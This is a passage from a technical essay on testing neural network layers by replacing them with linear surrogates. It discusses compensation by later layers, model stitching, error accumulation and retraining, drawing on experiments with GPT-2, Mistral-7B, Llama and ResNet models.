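In a residual network, one can check whether later layers compensate for the surrogate's error by recording their outputs in the original network and holding them fixed while the surrogate runs. The error then reaches the output only along the residual path. If accuracy drops much more than it does when the later layers run normally, those layers were compensating. The check works best in the second half of a network. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect on the logits,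 although removing them does great harm through their effect on later layers.

### Equal accuracy with different information

A surrogate can also preserve accuracy while passing on quite different information. The clearest evidence comes from model stitching, which joins the first part of one trained network to the last part of another with a fitted linear map and keeps both parts frozen. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that the stitched network can be highly accurate even when the two networks don't represent similar information, although researchers have often taken high accuracy as a sign that they do.

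In one experiment, they trained a network to classify plain coloured images with no digits. They then stitched its first part to the last part of a greyscale digit classifier, and trained the map between them on the coloured images. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit classifier on digits. The digit classifier's later layers had learned to tell shapes apart, but they could also classify activations that contained no information about shape.

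Smith and colleagues went further and left out the first network. They drew a random vector for each class, added noise to make many samples, and passed these through a trained map into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 100% when the map fed into the fourth residual block or a later one, but only 4.77% when it fed into the first. The original classifier scored 76.13% on real photographs. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers. Their explanation is that the later layers only need inputs that form a separate cluster for each class, and a linear map can move the clusters to positions those layers can classify.

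A surrogate trained on the final loss is a stitch within a single network, so the criticism fully applies to it. The criticism applies less to a least-squares surrogate, because that surrogate is fitted to reproduce the layer's actual activations, and mapping a 7 to the cluster for 8 wouldn't improve the fit. But the network's accuracy with a least-squares surrogate also depends mainly on whether the classes stay apart, and the surrogate may lose everything else the layer computed.

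Suppose each digit in a training set has its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, and a layer computes features of both colour and shape. A surrogate that reproduced only the colour features could keep the accuracy at 100%. On digits with random backgrounds, the original network might still do well by relying on shape, while the network with the surrogate would fail. Before concluding that the surrogate does what the layer did, one should therefore compare the two networks on data that separate such cues and check whether they make the same mistakes.

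### Inputs the later layers never received

A large drop can also mislead, because a linear surrogate may produce activations that never occurred during training. For a ReLU unit with standard normal input z, the best linear fit is z/2 + 0.40, which is negative for 21% of inputs, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The fit's outputs also vary less than the unit's. The later layers were not trained on such activations and may handle them badly. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing.

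An invented network shows how much this can matter. It has to decide whether z, a standard normal number, is greater than 1. It computes

h = max(z, 0)
r = max(−h, 0)
score = h + 100r

and answers "yes" if the score is greater than 1. Since h is never negative, r is always zero. The weight of 100 is left over from the random starting weights, and training never changed it because it never affected the score. The network is right every time.

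Replacing h with the least-squares surrogate lowers accuracy by 25 points. For 21% of inputs, those with z below about −0.82, the surrogate is negative enough for the leftover weight to push the score above 1, and the network wrongly answers "yes". For another 4%, those with z between 1 and 1.2, the surrogate is too small and the network wrongly answers "no".

The task needs no nonlinearity here, since the linear map 0.9 + 0.1z gives the right answer for practically every input. It does so because it exceeds 1 exactly when z does and is negative only if z is below −9. It is a terrible copy of h, with an R² of −0.47. The 25-point drop therefore measures how badly the later layers handle the least-squares surrogate's outputs, rather than how heavily the network relies on the bend in h.

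Real networks are unlikely to contain anything so extreme, and a least-squares surrogate is gentler than deletion because it preserves the layer's average output and its linear dependence on the input. One can still test for this kind of damage by shuffling the surrogate's errors between examples and adding them to the original layer's outputs. The activations then keep their original information but also contain a disturbance of the same size and in the same directions as the surrogate's errors. If accuracy falls about as much as it did with the surrogate, sensitivity to disturbance may be enough to explain the drop. If it falls much less, the surrogate's drop depends on which inputs it gets wrong, which is better evidence that the layer's nonlinear output contributed something specific.

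### Claims the evidence supports

A drop in accuracy supports a narrower claim than one about the layer's function, and that claim has to specify the surrogate family, the data and the score. Balogh's result for layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium supports the claim that replacing the layer's feed-forward block with a map Wx + b, fitted by ridge regression on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, raises perplexity by 1.6% on similar text. Calling the block nearly linear would require the fit's R², and calling it unimportant would require the change in perplexity when the block is removed.

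Whipp's result for the first feed-forward block of llama-160m shows only that the least-squares linear map fitted on Wikipedia text is a bad substitute, as measured by perplexity on that text. Ruling out every linear map would take further evidence, such as a linear map that is trained directly on the model's loss and still performs badly.

If accuracy drops only slightly with the surrogate but a great deal with the best constant, one can say that the network depends on the layer and that, on the data tested, a linear map supplies most of what the network depends on. If the surrogate is lifted, the claim must also specify the added features. For example, in Aswani and colleagues' digit network, a linear forecast from ten added ReLU layers can replace the third hidden layer with a drop of 1.40 points in accuracy on MNIST test images.

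Comparing the complexity of two layers requires a different experiment. One could set an acceptable drop in accuracy, say 1 point, and find the smallest dictionary of polynomial features that keeps the drop within that limit when each layer is replaced. A layer that needs third-order terms would then count as more complex than one that needs only a linear map, at least for that task and that kind of feature. An unimportant layer would pass with the smallest dictionary however complex its function, so the comparison makes sense only between layers the network needs.

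## Replacing several layers and retraining afterwards

Replacing any one feed-forward block in layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear surrogate raises perplexity by at most 2.5%. When Balogh replaced all twelve blocks at once, perplexity rose by 246%. The sum of the single-layer increases can therefore be far from the increase caused by replacing several layers together.

### Costs above and below the sum

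One reason is redundancy. Suppose two successive layers, A and B, both compute h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the XOR inputs, which the residual path carries past A unchanged. The network answers "yes" if

x₁ + x₂ − 1.5(h_A + h_B)

is greater than 0.5. The least-squares surrogate for either layer is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, as in the earlier XOR network.

| x₁, x₂ | Right answer | Original score | Score with one surrogate | Score with both |
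|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | no | −1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

Replacing either layer alone keeps every score on the correct side of 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change. Replacing both leaves only the input (1, 1) classified correctly, and accuracy falls by 75 points. The self-repair that researchers have found in language models could work in a similar way, since a later layer may be unable to compensate once a surrogate replaces it.

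Replacing two layers together can also lower accuracy by less than the sum of the drops from replacing each alone. Suppose the task is to decide whether at least one input is 1, and the score is x₁ + x₂ + 8h_A − 8h_B, with the same threshold. Replacing A alone lowers accuracy by 25 points, and replacing B alone lowers it by 75. Replacing both leaves accuracy unchanged, because the two surrogates make the same error and the subtraction cancels it.

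Accuracy also can't fall much further once a model is close to guessing. Erdogan and colleagues report that deleting eight whole layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowers its average benchmark score from 70.2 to 40.2, and deleting twelve lowers it to 43.9.

In GPT-2 Medium, replacing several layers together raises average loss by more than the sum of the single-layer increases. If those increases added up, replacing layers 10 to 13 would raise perplexity by 7% to 10%, and replacing layers 4 to 15 would raise it by 21% to 34%. Balogh measured increases of 17.9% and 246%, which means that loss rose by about twice the sum for the four layers and at least four times the sum for the twelve. The comparison is rough because the single-layer and joint experiments used different stretches of text and different sequence lengths, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap for twelve layers.

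Accuracy also falls faster as more attention modules are replaced. In Mistral-7B, replacing 12 modules lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, and replacing 16 lowers it by 11.4. This is weaker evidence because Erdogan and colleagues replace modules in order of linearity score, best first, so the last four may simply be harder to imitate.

### How errors travel forward

For surrogates that directly follow one another in a residual network, one can write down exactly what happens to an error. Let dₙ be the difference between the altered and the original activations entering layer n. Let eₙ be the error that the layer's surrogate, Wₙx + bₙ, would make on the original activations. Then

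dₙ₊₁ = (I + Wₙ)dₙ + eₙ

Each surrogate adds its own error and also transforms the error from earlier surrogates. If I + Wₙ multiplies an error by 1.2 at every layer, the error is about 2.5 times as large after five layers. If Wₙ multiplies the error by −0.5, I + Wₙ halves it at each layer.

The rest of the network is nonlinear, so the formula doesn't cover it. Attention modules, normalization steps and the remaining feed-forward blocks receive altered activations, and their outputs can push the inputs of later surrogates outside the range used for fitting, which is called distribution shift. For example, if a layer computes x² and its inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6, with an error of at most 1/6 on that range. If earlier replacements push an input to 1.5, the line gives 1.33, while the layer would give 2.25.

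*ViT-AdaLA* (2026) replaces standard attention in the vision transformer DINOv2-L with linear attention, which takes less computation but is still nonlinear in its input. The errors of the individual layers add up to 0.35, but the discrepancy at the network's output is 2.28 when every layer is replaced. The paper cautions that the ratio is not an amplification factor, because the two numbers come from different places in the network and have different scales. Its more general point, that minimizing each local error may not minimize their combined effect, also applies to linear surrogates.

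### Five blocks in sequence

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati reports a more severe failure from replacing five whole transformer blocks in sequence. R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the sequence, and perplexity rose by 151. Salfati attributes this to both accumulated error and distribution shift.

The paper doesn't name the model, but it was probably GPT-2, where R² is about 0.95 in every block. In Mistral 7B, R² is that high only near the end, so a front-to-back sequence of five blocks is unlikely to start at 0.94. A back-to-front sequence could start near 0.94, and R² would then fall because the earlier blocks are less linear. Distribution shift could not cause that fall, because every block would still receive its original inputs.

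If the model was GPT-2, the five replaced blocks were nearly half of its twelve. If its original perplexity was also 47, the figure the paper gives in another experiment, perplexity roughly quadrupled, to 198. It is also unclear whether Salfati refitted the later surrogates on the altered activations. If so, an R² of 0.60 means that even a newly fitted linear map approximated the fifth block poorly. If not, the surrogate may have fit poorly only because its inputs had changed since it was fitted.

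Salfati's recommendation to replace at most one contiguous block seems too strict as a general rule. When Erdogan and colleagues replaced whole layers of Mistral-7B with linear surrogates, the model's average benchmark score fell from 70.2 to 66.1 with four layers replaced, 59.4 with eight and 49.4 with twelve. These losses are substantial, but replacing four layers didn't make the model collapse.

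### Fitting all at once or in sequence

The simplest procedure is to record activations from the original network, fit every surrogate on them, and insert all the surrogates at once. Erdogan and colleagues do this in their main experiments. Each surrogate after the first then receives inputs containing errors from earlier surrogates, which were absent from the data it was fitted on.

Sequential refitting starts with the earliest layer to be replaced. The researcher replaces it, runs the data through the altered network and records the activations x̂ that now reach the next layer to be replaced. The next surrogate can be fitted to either F(x̂), the output the original layer would produce from the altered input, or F(x), the layer's output in the original network. Fitting to F(x) also trains the surrogate to correct errors introduced by the earlier replacements.

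*Accelerating Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Classification and Detection* (2015) compressed image classifiers with low-rank maps. It used F(x), the layer's output in the original network, as the target because errors accumulated rapidly when layers were fitted independently. That is a sensible choice for building a smaller network, but F(x̂), the original layer's output on the input altered by earlier replacements, is a cleaner target for studying a layer. A surrogate fitted to F(x) may learn to correct errors from those earlier replacements, which the layer itself never did.

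A linear surrogate can do little to correct the errors of earlier surrogates. The error of a least-squares surrogate is uncorrelated with its inputs on the fitting data. A surrogate that directly follows it receives only a linear function of those inputs, so it can't predict any of that error. Refitting a run of consecutive surrogates can do no better than the best single linear map from the run's first input to its last output. If only the feed-forward blocks are replaced, the attention modules between them add nonlinear features and information from other positions, which a later surrogate may be able to use to correct some of the error.

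Shopkhoev and colleagues avoid chains of surrogates by replacing a whole run of blocks with a single matrix. They apply it to the output of the last feed-forward block before the deleted run, just before that output is added to the residual path. They then merge the matrix with that block's final weight matrix, so the compressed model needs no extra layer. This method measures the performance lost by replacing the whole run, but it can't divide that loss among the deleted blocks.

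Refitting doesn't guarantee a better network. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) examines the same idea for quantization, which rounds a network's weights to save memory. For a given altered input, the least-squares correction brings a layer's output closer to its target, at least before rounding. But from the second layer on, the layers of the corrected and uncorrected networks receive different inputs, so an improvement measured on the same input doesn't show which network ends up closer to the original. The same uncertainty applies to linear surrogates, even though they don't involve rounding.

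Erdogan and colleagues compressed Mistral-7B in several rounds, ranking the attention modules again as they went. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Attention modules replaced | Selected and fitted on the original network | Selected in several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 63.6 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 57.7 |

The sequential procedure did worse, but it also chose different modules, including earlier ones that are harder to linearize. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the poor choices to the altered activations, which made the ranking inconsistent. The result is a reason to be careful about re-ranking layers in an altered network. It isn't evidence against refitting, because testing that would require replacing the same modules in both cases.

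### What retraining changes

With all other weights fixed, the experiment tests whether the trained network was using a layer's nonlinearity. If the researcher retrains the other weights afterwards, it tests whether the network can learn to work without that nonlinearity. In the XOR network with layers A and B, replacing both reduces accuracy to 25%. If a third layer had idle ReLU units, retraining could make that layer compute h, and accuracy would return to 100% even though the original network depended entirely on A and B.

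Retraining can also repair damage that has little to do with the missing nonlinearity, such as later layers responding poorly to unfamiliar activations. A drop in performance is therefore better evidence that the task needs the nonlinearity at that point in the network if the drop remains after long retraining.

In 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced the layers with the highest linearity scores, one after another, with linear maps trained to imitate them. Perplexity rose less than when they removed the layers without replacing them.

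Balogh trained the rest of the network instead. He replaced twelve feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Medium with fitted linear maps, one at a time, working outwards from the middle. He kept each map frozen and fine-tuned the other weights for 50 steps before replacing the next block, then for a final 200 steps after the twelfth replacement.

| Blocks replaced | Perplexity after fine-tuning | Change from original |
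|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fine-tuning) | 27.17 | |
| 1 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 4 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 6 | 28.47 | +4.8% |
| 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

Balogh concludes that five blocks can be made linear with no loss in performance, but the original model in the first row was not fine-tuned. The comparison therefore combines the harm from linearization with the gain from training on Wikipedia text. If the same fine-tuning would have lowered the intact model's score to 24.65 or below, which seems likely, then replacing the five blocks raises the score by at least 10%.

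Replacing the blocks gradually had no visible final benefit over replacing them all at once. When Balogh replaced all twelve at once, 300 steps of fine-tuning reduced the rise in perplexity from 246% to 72%. Gradual replacement also ended at 72%, after 800 steps. Both methods used little training, so these results don't show how much the model could eventually recover.

### Were some feed-forward blocks harmful?

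In a longer experiment, Balogh replaced only the blocks in layers 10 to 13 and fine-tuned on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The linearized model ended up with lower perplexity than the original, and Balogh concludes that the nonlinear blocks in those layers had been "actively harmful". The table lists this result with the others from the same experiment, and its two approximate perplexities are calculated from the reported percentages.

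| Model | Perplexity | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.98 | |
| Four blocks linearized, no fine-tuning | 27.09 | +17.9% |
| Four blocks linearized, 2,000 steps | 20.64 | −10.2% |
| Four blocks linearized, longer training | about 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Original blocks kept, same training budget | about 19.6 | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of linear maps and original blocks | 19.00 | −17.3% |

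A fair comparison gives the intact model the same amount of training. The linearized model's perplexity is then about 1.5% higher, so most of its apparent improvement came from fine-tuning. The difference is small and appears to come from a single run, so it may not be reliable, but it doesn't suggest that the linear maps improve the model. The result shows that fine-tuning can remove nearly all of the initial 17.9% increase in perplexity.

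Balogh's case that the nonlinear blocks are harmful therefore rests on the gated model, the only one to beat the fine-tuned original. Its gates mix the outputs of the linear map and the original block instead of choosing between them, and they gave the nonlinear blocks an average weight of 0.356. This mixture had about 4% lower perplexity than the fully linear version. If the blocks were harmful, a gate could have improved the model by shutting them off. The gated model also had more parameters than the fine-tuned original, because it added linear maps and gates. A better control would give the original model the same extra linear paths and train everything for the same time.

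Balogh also found gates that lowered perplexity at 4 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium without fine-tuning the model. The largest reduction was 0.10%, and Balogh had picked the best of four gates at each layer, so chance could account for reductions this small.

Performance on other text weakens the case further. On LAMBADA, a collection of fiction passages, the linearized model's perplexity was 38.6% higher than the original's after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. The surrogates, which Balogh had fitted on Wikipedia text, seem to have caused most of this increase, because perplexity was already 36.7% higher before any fine-tuning, when the linear maps were the only change. Balogh, however, attributes the increase to fine-tuning on Wikipedia, not to linearization.

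Whipp's control also counts against the idea that linearization improves a model. Whipp trained either the replacement alone or the original block alone, for the same 200 steps. The table shows changes in perplexity from the untouched models' 64.25 for GPT-2 and 41.17 for llama-160m. It adds two more blocks to the earlier result for GPT-2's block 1, and includes the best of the more flexible replacements Whipp tried for each block.

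| Block | Linear map, untrained | Linear map, trained | Best other replacement, trained | Original block, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | +0.77 | −6.92 | −17.25 | −20.70 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | +4.70 | +2.02 | −14.36 | −20.39 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | +16.21 | −5.64 | −6.52 | −16.01 |

The original block outperforms every replacement in Whipp's test. Replacing GPT-2's block 1 with the trained linear map leaves perplexity 32% above the control, a far larger gap than in Balogh's experiment. This is probably because the two researchers trained different weights. Whipp's linear map has 0.59 million weights to adapt to Wikipedia, compared with 4.7 million in the original block. Balogh trained the rest of the network in both models, so they had similar capacity to adapt.

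Erdogan and colleagues also trained only the surrogates, and gained little. They replaced attention modules in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then trained low-rank corrections to the linear maps on web text. The intact model's average benchmark score was 63.6. With 12 modules replaced, training raised the average from 62.4 to 62.5, and with 16 replaced, from 56.8 to 58.2. The linear maps receive no information from other positions, and training can't change that, which may explain the small gains.

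### Training a network to become more linear

Training can also determine which units to linearize. In *Nonlinear Advantage*, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023) trained image classifiers with ReLUs, then replaced each ReLU with a PReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope α. A PReLU is a ReLU when α = 0 and the identity when α = 1. Each channel, a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image, had its own slope.

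They resumed training with an added penalty:

ω Σ|1 − αᵢ|^0.5

The penalty pushes slopes towards 1, more strongly when ω is larger. Once a channel's slope passed 0.99, the channel was frozen as linear. All the other weights kept training, so they could adjust to the channels that remained nonlinear.

Most of the nonlinearity could be removed with a modest loss of accuracy. ResNet-56 is an image classifier with residual connections, so a path from input to output can go through or around each residual block. If both are equally likely, a path in the original network passes through about 28 nonlinear units on average. One linearized version averaged 2.7 and classified 90.59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a normally trained network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a version averaging 3.1 reached 67.64%, compared with 69.9% for normal training. Some paths still pass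 through many more nonlinear units than these averages.

For a given penalty and task, networks of different widths and depths ended up with roughly the same number of nonlinear channels per layer and similar average path lengths. Paths were generally longer for harder tasks. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff infer that most of a trained network's nonlinear capacity goes unused. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that the network can be trained to work with much less of it. The original network may have spread its computation over many units, and further training may then have concentrated it in a few.

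The location of the remaining nonlinearity depended on the architecture. Without residual connections, ResNet-56 kept it in a connected block of middle layers, and many other layers became completely linear. With residual connections, it was spread more evenly through the network, in stripes that matched the placement of the connections. In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, the middle layers are among those that do the least harm when replaced. But a retrained network may not keep its nonlinearity where the original used it most, and in the network without residual connections, the block moved when the task changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

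Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff also tested whether new networks could learn the tasks with the same channels linear from the start.

| Task | Residual connections | Original accuracy | Linearized after training | Same pattern, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 92.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 84.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
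| CIFAR-100 | no | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the new networks did about as well as those linearized after training. On CIFAR-100 they did worse, and the gap was 9.5 points for networks without residual connections. In a separate test, the researchers linearized about 80% of the channels at different times during training. Accuracy was higher when they started later, with the largest differences in the first 15 epochs (passes through the training data). So nonlinearity may have helped a network learn the task even if the finished network can be trained to work without it.
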